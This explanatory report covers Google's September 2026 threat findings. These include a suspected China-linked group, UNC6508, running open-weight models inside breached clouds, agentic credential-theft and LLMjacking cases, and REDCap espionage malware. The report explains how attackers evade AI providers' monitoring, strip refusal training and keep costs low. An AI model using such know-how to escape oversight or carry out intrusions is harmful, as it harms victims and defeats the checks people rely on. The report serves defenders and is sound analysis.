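# China-linked espionage groups and AI inside breached networks: Google's September 2026 report

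## What did Google report in September 2026, and what does a reader need to know first?

On 8 September 2026, Google reported that it suspected a China-linked espionage group, UNC6508, of installing AI models inside cloud computing environments the group had breached. The same report described two efforts by China-linked hackers to build software that would let AI carry out parts of a break-in with little human help. Some news outlets combined these findings into one story about Chinese hackers running AI agents on breached networks, but the fuller accounts of the report keep them separate.

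### The report and its dates

The findings come from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google unit that tracks hacking groups. They appear in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in an edition subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy – The Evolution of Adversarial AI". The series covers how these groups misuse Gemini, Google's own AI model, and other companies' AI tools.

Only part of the September edition concerns China. The edition's most striking case was criminal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). A suspected financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure. The attacker built a system of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, and used it to collect thousands of passwords and access keys in under six hours. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers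 Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) puts the total at more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Google's report also covers poisoned open-source software, the theft of companies' AI models for ransom, and Russian and Iranian uses of AI.

The report came out in the third quarter of 2026, but it mostly covers activity that GTIG tracked in the second, from April to June. This lag is normal for the series, and the February 2026 edition likewise described the last quarter of 2025. These dates are approximate, because in the executive summary GTIG counts from the release of the previous edition in May.

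The lag matters most for what Google said it had not seen. SiliconANGLE reported that GTIG had observed no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, limits the statement to pipelines for exploiting zero-days (software flaws the maker does not yet know about). This narrower version is easier to reconcile with the six-hour campaign, which ran with very little human input. Either way, the statement described the spring and summer. On 16 November GTIG published its next edition, "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". That day Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that the hackers had used an AI system called exploit_agent.

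### Where Google's evidence comes from

Google brought two teams together in GTIG, Mandiant and the Threat Analysis Group (Tarre, 2026, *Google rolls out new naming system for cyber threat actors*). Mandiant is a security company that Google bought in 2022. Its investigators do incident response, working out what happened after a break-in and helping the victim remove the intruders. The Threat Analysis Group was Google's in-house team for tracking government-backed hackers.

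According to Mitchell, the September findings draw on Mandiant's incident response, GTIG's wider tracking of hacking groups, and activity Google detects through its own platforms and security systems. Gemini is one of those platforms. Each of these sources misses some activity.

Incident responders can examine the victim's machines, the logs and any files the intruders left behind. These provide strong evidence about a single network, but only for victims who noticed something and called for help. Intruders also often delete logs, and investigators normally cannot look inside the attacker's computers.

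When hackers use Gemini, Google can see what they asked for. In its May 2026 edition, Google described one group, UNC2814, that told the model to act as a senior security auditor to support research into software flaws. Requests like these can reveal plans, including ones that fail before leaving any trace on a victim's network. Google mostly cannot see what hackers do with the answers, or what they ask other companies' models or models they run themselves.

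GTIG's own research covers malware samples, the servers hackers use and the forums where they trade. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average black-market prices for AI-related accounts more than doubled during the year, a finding that presumably comes from this kind of research. Much of the research relies on inference. The price rise, for example, is evidence of demand but doesn't show who is buying the accounts or why.

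A group that tries to build an attack tool with Gemini leaves Google a written record of the attempt, but a model running inside a victim's cloud sends no requests to any AI company and is discovered only if somebody examines that cloud. Neither SiliconANGLE nor *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains how GTIG made the UNC6508 finding or how many clouds it involved, so the finding doesn't show whether running models this way is rare or common.

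### Names, "China-linked" and "suspected"

Google gives a cluster of hacking activity a UNC number (for "uncategorized") when its analysts think several incidents are related but cannot yet assign them to a named group. UNC6508 is one such cluster. In June, The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) described it as relatively new and little known.

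Better-understood groups used to get different labels, such as APT44 or FIN11. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat" and usually marks a state-backed group, while FIN marks a financially motivated one. In July 2026 Google began to replace these labels with two-word names, which it announced in *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). The first word identifies the group and the second gives its category. SecurityWeek lists the main categories as Castle for China, Ion for Iran, Neptune for North Korea, Relic for Russia and Comet for criminal gangs, so Google ties Basin Castle and Ravine Castle to China. "Basin" and "Ravine" probably have no meaning, since *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats* (Amir, 2026) describes the new names as randomly generated. But some groups kept a familiar word, such as APT44, the Russian group long known as Sandworm, which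 became Sandworm Relic.

Google renamed several dozen of the most active groups first and kept the old names searchable, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *Agentic Flows & API, and Threat Actor Naming Updates* (2026). Reports from late 2026 therefore mix old and new names. Coverage of the September report, for example, still referred to UNC6508 by its number, so the lack of a Castle name is not evidence against a Chinese link.

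"China-linked" groups, which Google calls "PRC-nexus" or "China-nexus", are those it judges to be connected with the Chinese state or its interests. Google can use the label without naming a ministry or a military unit, or claiming that an official ordered a particular break-in. China disputes even a connection. Morris, in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, notes that the Chinese embassy rejected the hacking allegations.

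"Suspected" expresses a further doubt, and the press accounts apply it to slightly different claims. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) calls UNC6508 a China-nexus actor without qualification, but describes it as suspected of breaking into the clouds to set up AI models. Ticong likewise writes that GTIG suspects UNC6508 of carrying out the activity. SiliconANGLE also calls the group's Chinese link "alleged". GTIG probably saw models in breached clouds but was not certain who had put them there, so a reader can accept that UNC6508 works for Chinese interests and still doubt that it installed the models.

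### The stages of an intrusion

Security companies divide a break-in into stages, using slightly different terms. The sequence below combines the stages listed in Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 tracker with those in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic's account of hackers who misused its AI model, Claude.

1. Reconnaissance: the hackers study the target from outside, to learn which of its computers face the internet, what software they run and who works there.
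2. Preparation: they look for a flaw in that software, or write a phishing message to trick an employee into giving up a password.
3. Exploitation: they use the flaw or the password to get in.
4. Command and control: they set up a channel through which they can send orders to the machines they now hold.
5. Credential harvesting and lateral movement: they collect passwords and access keys, and use them to move from one machine to the next.
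6. Exfiltration: they sort through the data they have found and copy out what they want.

Real intrusions return to earlier stages and skip others. Everything after stage 3 is called post-exploitation, and in espionage it can last a long time. Dwell time is how long an intruder goes undiscovered, and it exceeded a year in some of UNC6508's earlier break-ins.

Google's findings involve different stages of an attack. One of the two Chinese efforts to automate intrusions concerned early work such as port scanning, which means checking which of a computer's network entrances are open. The other extended to exploitation and post-exploitation. Hackers can install a model in a victim's cloud only after they have broken in, but they could then use it for any stage of an attack, including reconnaissance against another target.

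### Models, scripts and agents

The AI models discussed here are mostly language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. Most people use a model through its developer's servers, so the developer can check every request for misuse and close the account. This is called API monitoring, after the application programming interface (API) that other software uses to send requests.

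The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters. Anyone can download them and run the model on a suitable computer, and the developer does not see the requests.

How much a model can do by itself is a separate question. For example, the treasurer of a sports club might have a folder of 200 receipts and want a table of spending by month.

With a chatbot, the treasurer pastes in the text of some receipts and asks for a table. The model replies, then does nothing until the next message. The treasurer still has to open the files, copy the text and notice that the March receipts are missing.

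A script is an ordinary program that follows fixed steps without AI. It opens each file, looks for the date and total where its author expected them, and adds up the figures. It processes 200 receipts in a second or two, but a handwritten receipt or one in a foreign currency will make it stop or enter a wrong number.

With an agent, the treasurer asks once. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, in this case one for opening files and another for editing a spreadsheet. The model opens a receipt, reads it, fills in a row and moves on to the next. If a receipt is in euros, it looks up the exchange rate. If the total doesn't match the bank statement, it goes back to find the error. The model chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, without a list of steps written in advance.

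The agent framework is the software around the model. It passes the model's choices to the tools, returns the results to the model, stores notes and holds the standing instructions. A multi-agent framework can run several agents at once, such as one to read receipts and another to check the sums.

Whether a model is open-weight does not determine whether it is used as an agent. The treasurer could download an open-weight model and use it only as a chatbot, or build an agent on a model that a company hosts. Finding a model on a breached computer therefore does not by itself show that an agent was running there.

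### How the findings became a headline

The table sets out the four cases that the coverage tended to mix, as SiliconANGLE and Mitchell describe them.

| Case | Who | Use of AI | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in breached clouds | UNC6508 (suspected) | Open-weight models on victims' cloud computers | Models in place |
| Automated testing framework | A China-linked espionage group | Gemini, to design a tool that would scan targets and reason about its next steps | An attempt to build it; Google disabled the assets involved |
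| Exploitation and post-exploitation pipeline | A separate China-linked group | Several models, to write attack scripts and phishing lures and to fix errors | Experiments |
| Six-hour credential theft | A suspected financially motivated attacker | A multi-agent framework | Thousands of stolen credentials |

Only the criminal case in the table combines working agents with a breached network. Its traffic came from the victim's own internet addresses, which made it look legitimate. For the China-linked groups, the report described models in breached clouds and, separately, unfinished automation.

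The headline originated with NBC News, which ran "Chinese hackers are running AI on stolen networks to avoid detection, Google says". It omits "suspected" but is otherwise close to the UNC6508 finding, because it refers to AI rather than agents. "Detection" here mainly means detection by AI companies, which monitor their own services.

Other outlets added AI agents to the story when they retold it. KFBK News Radio's *Chinese Hackers Use AI On Stolen Networks To Speed Up Attacks* (2026) links to NBC's article but opens by saying that Chinese groups are using AI agents on compromised networks to automate attacks. Its next paragraph gives the six-hour figure without mentioning that it comes from a criminal case. It then adds research on Chinese-speaking hackers that is separate from Google's work and comes from Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Morris, who also links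 to NBC, puts the six-hour figure directly after a sentence about China-linked hackers.

A version of the merged claim then entered a public database, the OECD's incident monitor. The AI-generated entry, *Chinese Hackers Use AI to Automate and Conceal Cyberattacks* (2026), describes Chinese state-linked hackers as using models on compromised networks both to automate intrusions and to evade detection. The short entry also includes a sentence about AI-generated rumours of natural disasters in Yongfeng County, which are unrelated to Google's report.

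## Who is UNC6508, and why does Google link it to China?

UNC6508 is an espionage group that has broken into medical, academic and military research institutions in the United States and Canada since at least September 2023. Google mentioned the group in a February 2026 report, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America*. Most public knowledge of it comes from a longer report, *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, which Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026) wrote for GTIG. Google published it on 15 June, three months before the report on AI models in breached clouds. The June report discusses AI only as a subject the group wanted to read about and mentions no use of AI by the hackers.

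### The break-in at a medical research university

GTIG reconstructed one intrusion in detail, at an unnamed North American medical research university. The hackers got in during September 2023 and were still active there in November 2025.

The group entered through a server running REDCap (Research Electronic Data Capture), a web application that medical researchers use to build surveys and manage study databases. GTIG could not confirm how the group broke in. REDCap lets administrators keep an old version running beside the current one, and GTIG saw the group checking several organisations' servers for old versions with security flaws. CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected* notes that REDCap's developers issued several patches for critical flaws during 2023. A server would still have been exposed if its administrator installed the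 patched version but left the old one in place.

Once on the server, the hackers explored it and collected passwords for its database and for service accounts, which programs use rather than people. Three months later they installed INFINITERED, malware written specially for REDCap, and hid it inside the application's own files. It did three jobs:

- It recorded usernames and passwords as people logged in, encrypted them and stored them in an ordinary REDCap database table.
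- It gave the hackers a backdoor, through which they could run commands, search the database and copy files. Their instructions travelled inside what looked like normal visits to the website.
- It survived upgrades. When an administrator installed a new version of REDCap, INFINITERED inserted its own code into the new files.

Updating the software, the standard defence against flaws, would have carried the malware into the new version. Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of Suzu Labs, told Alger (2026) that this was the most concerning part of the campaign.

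INFINITERED collected passwords for more than a year before the hackers moved further into the network. Some of the login details from REDCap also worked on other systems, and the group used them to take over an administrator account that controlled the university's email settings.

Many office suites let an administrator write "content compliance" rules, which act on any email containing certain words or patterns. An employer might use one to stop staff from sending confidential records outside the organization. UNC6508 wrote a rule that sent a blind copy of each matching message to a Gmail account it controlled. Neither the sender nor the recipient would have noticed. The Straits Times reported that the rule had nearly 150 search terms. Once it was in place, the group could keep receiving new emails without breaking in again. GTIG had not seen a China-linked group use this technique before.

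Whitsell and colleagues describe the feature generally, as one found in many companies' products. In *A built-in Google Workspace feature became a Chinese espionage group's favourite exfiltration tool*, Constantin (2026) identifies the product as Google's. Google therefore hosted both the email system the group abused and the Gmail account that received the copies, which probably helped it reconstruct this step in such detail.

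The group also disguised where its traffic came from, using only US internet addresses to access the administrator account and the Gmail account. It connected through an obfuscation network, a collection of hacked home routers, rented servers and other devices that relay traffic to hide its origin. A login from a US address with the right password looks much like an employee's. The Gmail account came from a service that creates accounts in bulk, and the group used it only for the stolen email, so investigators could not tie it to the group's other activity.

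### Dwell time and number of victims

September 2023 to November 2025 is about 26 months, but accounts of the case often give a lower figure. Whitsell and colleagues write that the group went undetected for more than a year. UT Austin's *A hidden hand in the research lab* gives the same start and end dates but says the intrusion lasted more than 14 months.

The date of discovery is also unclear. CyberScoop reports that GTIG discovered the group in late 2025, but SecurityWeek says Google had been tracking it since early that year. Both could be right if Google first noticed the group elsewhere and found the university intrusion months later.

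Such a long stay is not unusual for a group of this kind. Bloomberg Government's *'Most Prevalent' Chinese Hackers Target Tech, Law Firms* (2025) reported that UNC5221, another suspected Chinese group, went unnoticed in its victims' networks for more than a year on average.

Google has not published a victim count for UNC6508, but it found INFINITERED at "multiple organizations" in the United States and Canada. Patrick Whitsell told CyberScoop that these were probably a fraction of the total, and that several other suspected break-ins were still under investigation. He based this estimate on how widely the group was searching and how long it had stayed hidden, rather than projecting from known cases. He also mentioned some evidence, which Google had not confirmed, that UNC6508 is a large group with several sub-teams.

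### What the group was looking for

The search terms in the email rule are the best evidence of the group's aims. They covered geostrategic policy, military strategy, advanced technology and medical research, and included the phone numbers and work email addresses of people in those fields. SecurityWeek lists AI, drones, naval assets, offensive cyber research, diplomatic bodies and military command units among the subjects. Several terms were misspelled, and the hackers had named the rule "Patroit". GTIG took the misspelled terms as a sign that a person was maintaining the list by hand.

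Most of the terms concerned defence and technology, which is odd for a rule on a medical university's email. Whitsell and colleagues think the list may point to targets beyond the medical institutions they identified. The group may have written one list to use against many organisations, or it may have expected medical researchers to correspond with people in defence. The victims included military health institutions.

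In Google's June report, AI was one of many topics in UNC6508's search terms. After the September report, Ticong wrote that the group had also targeted proprietary AI research, meaning work that its owner has not made public. CTech writes that the September report describes a broader pattern, in which state-aligned and criminal groups steal AI models, source code and internal research from healthcare, government and media organisations. The search terms show what UNC6508 was looking for, but the June report does not describe the contents of the emails the group received, so it does not establish how much AI research the group obtained.

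Research institutions are attractive targets for such a group. The ones GTIG identified work on subjects ranging from drug discovery to military readiness, and their combined research budget runs into billions of dollars. Many use REDCap, so hackers who have learned to attack it at one institution can try the same method at the next. Studies can last for years, which probably gives administrators a reason to leave old versions of REDCap running. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, told Cybersecurity Dive that hackers frequently target medical research and could later use the same access for disruption or extortion, which in a hospital could endanger patients.

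### What Google did about it

Google disabled the Gmail account, notified the organisations where it had found INFINITERED and offered to help them remove the malware. It also published technical signs of INFINITERED so that other institutions could search their own servers. It advised administrators to delete old versions of REDCap after upgrading and to require a second proof of identity at login, which would have made the stolen passwords much less useful.

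Whitsell and colleagues write that GTIG "disrupted the malicious infrastructure" of the group. CyberScoop reports more narrowly that Google disrupted some of the known infrastructure by disabling the Gmail account. That would have cut off one supply of stolen email but left the group able to start again with a new account and new victims. Whitsell expected the group to remain active, and according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*, the September report describes it as still researching AI tools.

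### The grounds for the China link

In its June report, GTIG said it had "high confidence" that a single group, UNC6508, was behind the break-ins it described, because they shared infrastructure, the hackers kept using INFINITERED on REDCap servers, and the targets were similar. That confidence did not cover the link with China, and none of this evidence identifies a country.

GTIG links UNC6508 to China mainly because of the group's priorities, which it judged to fit China's strategic interests and the past pattern of Chinese state espionage. GTIG did not state a confidence level for this judgement in its June report. Luke McNamara, GTIG's deputy chief analyst, told Reuters that the group's methods were also broadly consistent with many years of Chinese-linked hacking.

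Some of the search terms are stronger evidence of a link to China than others. Many governments would like to read about American military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, although China has an obvious reason to. The most specific clue is "Chikungunya", a mosquito-borne virus that stood out in a list mostly about defence. An outbreak of the disease began in China's Guangdong province in July 2025, while the group was still inside the university's network. But chikungunya occurs in many countries, and a single search term can't prove the link.

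The group's methods are weaker evidence of a link to China. China-linked groups now often use obfuscation networks, but other hackers can use them too, and their purpose is to hide where an attack comes from. The email rule doesn't support the link either, because GTIG had never seen a China-linked group use one in this way.

GTIG's published evidence makes a Chinese link likely but is circumstantial. GTIG names no hacker, company or government office, and cites no intercepted orders. It may have withheld other evidence, as investigators often do to avoid showing hackers how they were caught.

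The US government has sometimes gone much further in public. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two hacking tools and tied them to a Chinese contractor, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. The department listed China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army among the company's clients, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). The hackers in that case, whom the FBI calls QTFY, had also broken into the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency. QTFY and UNC6508 chose similar targets, but CyberScoop reported in June that UNC6508 did not overlap with any other publicly known group.

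Other publications add little independent support. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and hacking groups, repeats Google's findings in its entry on UNC6508 and cites the June report. CyberScoop describes the group as working at the behest of China's government, a stronger claim than Google's "PRC-nexus".

China has not accepted the link. Its embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June report, and The Straits Times, which carried the Reuters story, noted that Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning illegal hacking. Such denials, including the embassy's after the September report, do little to show whether Google is right about UNC6508.

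### Did UNC6508 install the AI models?

Separately from the China link, Google only suspects that UNC6508 used an AI model in its targets' clouds. Gizmodo goes further and says Google observed the group doing this.

In June, GTIG cited shared infrastructure and distinctive malware as evidence that UNC6508 was behind the intrusions. Press accounts of the September report mention no comparable evidence linking the group to the AI models. Gizmodo quotes GTIG as saying that UNC6508 was researching how to run open models locally and looking for vulnerabilities in AI models. This interest makes the group a plausible suspect, but by 2026 many hackers were interested in running their own models.

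## What was the AI doing in the breached clouds, and does running it there hide it?

Google suspects that UNC6508 put open-weight AI models in clouds it had breached, but the reporters who covered the finding did not explain what the models were used for. Running a model this way hides the hackers' requests from AI companies, but it does less to hide the hackers from the victim, whose computers run the model.

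### What Google observed

SiliconANGLE reports that GTIG observed suspected UNC6508 activity that involved deploying open-weight models inside compromised cloud environments. Deploying a model means copying its weights onto a computer and running a program that uses them to answer requests. According to SiliconANGLE, this kept the group's prompts away from the monitoring that commercial AI companies do.

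| Question | Answer in the coverage |
|---|---|
| Who did it? | UNC6508, suspected |
| What kind of model? | Open-weight |
| Which model, and how large? | Not stated |
| How many models? | SiliconANGLE writes of "models", Ticong of a single model |
| How many victims? | Not stated, though both write of more than one cloud environment |
| When, and for how long? | Not stated; the report mostly covers April to June 2026 |
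| What tasks did the models do? | Not stated |
| Did the models control any tools? | Not stated |

The model's name would help fill some of these gaps by showing roughly how capable the model was and how much computing power the hackers took. It might also show whether someone had altered the model to stop it refusing harmful requests.

UNC6508's record suggests possible uses, though no published evidence confirms any of them. The group's email rule at the medical research university could only match search terms. A language model could read the emails, find relevant ones that contained none of the terms, and summarise them in Chinese. A model running in the victim's own cloud could do this before the hackers copied anything out. The hackers could also have asked it to write or correct code.

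Or the group may only have been experimenting. Gizmodo reported that it was researching local models and AI vulnerabilities. Having a model to practise on would make that research easier.

### Does the evidence support the word "agent"?

The published evidence supports calling the AI a "model" but not an "agent". A model on a server only answers the requests it receives, which may come from a person typing or from an agent framework.

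Investigators could settle the matter by finding the framework's files, such as its standing instructions and stored notes, or logs showing that the model's answers became commands with no person in between. GTIG found framework files in a different case. CyberInsider describes an exposed server running a platform called Recon, which held a file of agent instructions, a knowledge file and a folder for the system's memory. None of the coverage mentions anything similar for UNC6508.

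The Recon server also accounts for the 23,800 stolen secrets, which news outlets have attributed inconsistently. CyberInsider connects them with this server, and Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, likewise treats them as separate from the six-hour campaign. International Business Times had attributed them to that campaign.

UNC6508 could have had an agent despite the lack of evidence for one. A framework and its model can run on different computers, so the hackers could have kept the framework on their own machine and sent its requests to a model in the victim's cloud. An investigator who examined only that cloud might find little besides the model.

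The limits of open-weight models don't rule out an agent either. Lawfare wrote that hackers could not simply ask such models to conduct fully automated campaigns, although the models did speed up experts' work. Google's November findings describe more automation. Otto reports that exploit_agent, the system that Google says attacked targets without human involvement, used locally hosted models alongside frontier models, the most capable available. Locally hosted models can therefore do at least part of the work in an automated attack, but this doesn't show what UNC6508 did with its models some months earlier.

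### Why use the victim's computers?

The obvious reason to run AI in a breached cloud is that the victim pays. Suppose hackers steal the login of an account that can create machines in an organisation's cloud. They order a powerful machine, and the cloud company starts it within minutes and adds the cost to the organisation's next bill. The hackers then copy a model onto the machine and send it requests.

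How much this saves them depends on the size of the model. To answer quickly, a computer has to hold all of the model's weights in memory, preferably the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. A simple formula gives the amount:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take up 2 bytes each, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes (GB). Users can round each number to 4 bits, or half a byte, which cuts the total to 35 GB but makes the model's answers somewhat worse.

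The table applies the formula to three sizes of model. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who requested models of the two smaller sizes. Forkast mentions the largest size when discussing what attackers could host with enough computing power. The last column assumes GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, a common size in data centres.

| Parameters | Memory at 2 bytes each | Memory at half a byte each | GPUs needed |
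|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 2, or 1 after rounding |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 70, or 18 after rounding |

These are minimum figures, because the computer also needs memory for the text it is working on.

Hackers could run the smallest of these models on a good laptop, without using anyone else's cloud. The middle one needs hardware that few people own, and the largest would fill several servers. At an assumed cloud price of $3 an hour per GPU (real prices vary widely), two GPUs would cost $144 a day and 18 would cost about $1,300.

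A state-backed espionage group could probably afford either sum, so saving money may not be its main reason for using a breached cloud. Renting GPUs would mean opening and paying for an account, which creates records investigators can follow. A breached organisation already has an account and a way to pay. Its machines may also be close to the data the hackers want and, as in the six-hour criminal campaign, give them legitimate addresses to work from.

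### Why AI companies cannot see the requests

API monitoring covers only the models that a company hosts. When hackers run an open-weight model in a victim's cloud, that cloud handles both the requests and the answers, so no AI company has any requests to check or an account to close.

The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. The attacker in Clark's case asked for a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama with the refusals already removed. F5, a security company, says open models generally have fewer usage controls and monitoring points. Ticong notes that, as a result, detection in the UNC6508 case depended more heavily on the victim's own cloud security.

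Hackers get this protection from any open-weight model, wherever they run it. Kimsuky, a North Korean group, has avoided detection by the major AI providers by running AI tools locally, according to a TechRadar story summarised in *This Week in NLP #404*. UNC6508 could have hidden its requests from AI companies just as well on its own computers. Using a victim's cloud gave it free computing power and a legitimate address, but also meant that another party could notice the model.

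Hackers who choose open models usually give up some capability. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models match a new frontier model within four to eight months, as reported in CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle*. That delay would matter to someone hunting for unknown software flaws, but much less to someone sorting stolen email.

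### Other thefts of computing power

Hackers were stealing access to AI well before the September report. In May 2024 Sysdig, the security company where Clark is director of threat research, named the practice LLMjacking, after "large language model". The thieves used stolen cloud logins to access AI services that the victims paid for, which Sysdig estimated could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. Hackers have since found other routes, and Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists five, including free public services, leaked access keys and private model servers left open to the internet.

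The September report describes one such theft from April 2026, which began with an exposed access token for GitHub, a website where programmers store code. A token is a string of characters that lets a program log in as a particular user. Mitchell writes that the attacker used the token to enter the victim's cloud, switched on AI services for businesses, installed software for connecting to models and created new machines. Cloud companies limit how many GPUs each customer can use, and the attacker then asked for a higher limit, which suggests plans to run a large model or handle many queries.

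Morris describes the result as "subsidized AI infrastructure". SiliconANGLE attributes this intrusion to "another attacker", separate from UNC6508, and does not connect it with China. The method also gave the attacker less privacy, because requests to a hosted AI service still pass through the provider's servers. Monitoring can catch them there, although they arrive under the victim's name.

In Sysdig's case, the attacker did not have to break into the computer that supplied the AI, because anyone on the internet could use it. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig's researchers saw someone connect a hacking tool to this server, which ran Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama requires no password unless the owner adds that protection. Independent researchers have counted about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries.

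The tool in this case was an agent that used the model on the server to identify the target's software, match it to known flaws, write code to exploit them and choose what to try next. The attacker used it for about eight and a half hours, adding stages along the way, and returned two days later. Every target was a practice system on a private network, so Sysdig appears to have caught the tool while its author was still building it. Clark traced the connections to home and small-business internet lines in India. Clark accepts that the tool could have a legitimate use, though taking the computing power was illegal.

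Criminals who resell access to AI models run up the largest bills. Mandiant and GTIG described a series of these cases on 2 November in Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Some victims incurred more than $100,000 of charges in a day, and a few reached $1 million before they cut off the thieves, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). One such business offered customers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a company it had breached with almost $1 million in costs, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026).

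The cases differ in who could have seen the requests and what the owner of the computers could have noticed.

| Case | What the attacker used | Who could see the requests | What the owner could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6508 (suspected) | Open-weight models it installed in breached clouds | The victim, by examining the machine | Computing use, stored model files, possibly new machines |
| GitHub token, April 2026 | AI services and GPUs in the victim's cloud | The AI provider, for hosted services; the victim, for its own machines | Newly enabled services, new machines, a request for more GPUs, the bill |
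| Open model server, June 2026 | A model that the server's owner had already installed | Anyone monitoring the server | Higher computing use, a server open to the internet |

### Does it hide the hackers from the victim?

Lee, a deputy director at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. The UNC6508 case fits that argument well for detection by AI companies, but the evidence on detection by the victim is mixed.

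Running a model locally does help intruders stay hidden in some ways. Many organisations watch for staff who send data to unapproved AI services, and a model inside the breached cloud creates no such traffic. The institutions UNC6508 prefers also make good cover. Ticong points out that research environments already use a lot of computing power, so an unauthorised AI workload is easier to overlook. A laboratory might run GPUs all weekend to analyse medical scans, and an administrator who saw two more in use could reasonably assume a colleague was using them.

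An owner who notices something may still not understand it. Clark writes that in the June case, the owner of an exposed server would see elevated computing use and an open port, but not a multi-stage attack. Clark adds that people who leave a server exposed usually aren't watching it.

But running a model also leaves traces that an intruder who only reads email would not. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fill 140 GB of storage, and somebody has to copy them into the cloud. If the hackers create a machine to run the model, the cloud's records normally show which account created it and when. Running the model on GPUs also spends the victim's money or leaves fewer GPUs for its own research.

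The victim may also be able to read the hackers' requests. In the June case, the attacker's tool sent its full instructions to the model every time, and Sysdig could reconstruct the tool's design because it could observe the server. Similarly, an investigator who found UNC6508's model in a victim's cloud while its logs or memory were intact might learn what the hackers wanted to know. If the group had used a hosted model, the AI company would have had that information, so the group may only have moved the evidence to a place where fewer people look.

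Cost is a weaker warning sign than the November figures suggest. Google contrasted those thefts with cryptojacking, in which hackers use a victim's computers to produce cryptocurrency and costs build up gradually. LLMjacking can cause a large spike within hours, and Sugue reports one incident with more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. But the people behind such spikes were often selling access to many customers. A few spies using one medium-sized model on two GPUs might add $144 a day at the price assumed above, less than 1% of a $100,000 daily bill. If they used GPUs that the victim already rented around the clock, the bill might not change.

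Hackers can also monitor the victim's bill. Sugue describes an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts while checking the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. That attacker wanted to avoid the cloud's controls, but a more patient one could use the billing data to keep spending low.

How much detectable activity an intruder creates also depends on what the model does. A model that summarises stolen documents can work on one machine without accessing the rest of the network. An agent that scans hundreds of computers and tries passwords on them creates activity that security software looks for, whether its model runs in the victim's cloud or elsewhere.

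John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told CyberScoop in February 2026 that some state groups, especially those focused on espionage, may not find the speed and scale of AI agents useful if the agents make operations easier to detect. He expected AI to help small criminal groups more than state-backed ones on average. Google's November report gave some support to his concern about detection, since the automated tools it described left conspicuous traces, as Otto reported.

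Hultquist's argument applies more to agents than to local models in general. A group that stayed in a university's network for about two years has good reason to avoid noisy automation, but it could still want a model that reads and translates. If UNC6508 did install the models, using them to read and translate seems to fit its past behaviour better than running agents.

By November, Hultquist was putting more weight on scale, telling Sugue that attackers want to use AI to gain an advantage of scale over defenders, and that they do so with agentic tools and by stealing access from third parties. This does not contradict the February remark, because the November report was about criminals, who can often accept discovery once they have the money, whereas a spy who is discovered loses access to future information.

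Google did find the models, so they were not invisible, but nobody can count the cases that victims and investigators have missed.

### What a defender can check

Victims are in the best position to find a model running in their own cloud, and most of the useful checks require no knowledge of AI. Ticong recommends treating unexplained cloud use as a possible security problem as well as a question of cost. Combined with the advice in Google's November report, which Sugue summarises, this gives a defender several things to look for:

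- **Computing use without an owner.** Someone should be able to match every new server, burst of GPU use or rise in cost to an approved project and a named person. In a busy research cloud this works better than looking for high use, because legitimate projects also use a lot.
- **AI services that nobody asked for.** In several of the November cases, the thieves switched on AI services that the victim had never used. Google advises organisations to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. This check would have applied to the April intrusion, but it could miss an open-weight model, which can run on an ordinary cloud machine.
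- **Model files and model servers.** Administrators can search for very large files that no project needs and for programs that serve models. Clark advises owners of legitimate model servers to keep them off the open internet and require a login.
- **Changes that a compromised account made.** An intruder may have created machines, scheduled jobs, new administrators or email-forwarding rules. UNC6508 used a rule of that last kind at the medical research university.

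Login alerts are not enough, because an intruder with a valid password looks like a member of staff. Spending limits help against resellers, who run up large bills quickly, but the cost of running a small model could stay below those limits.

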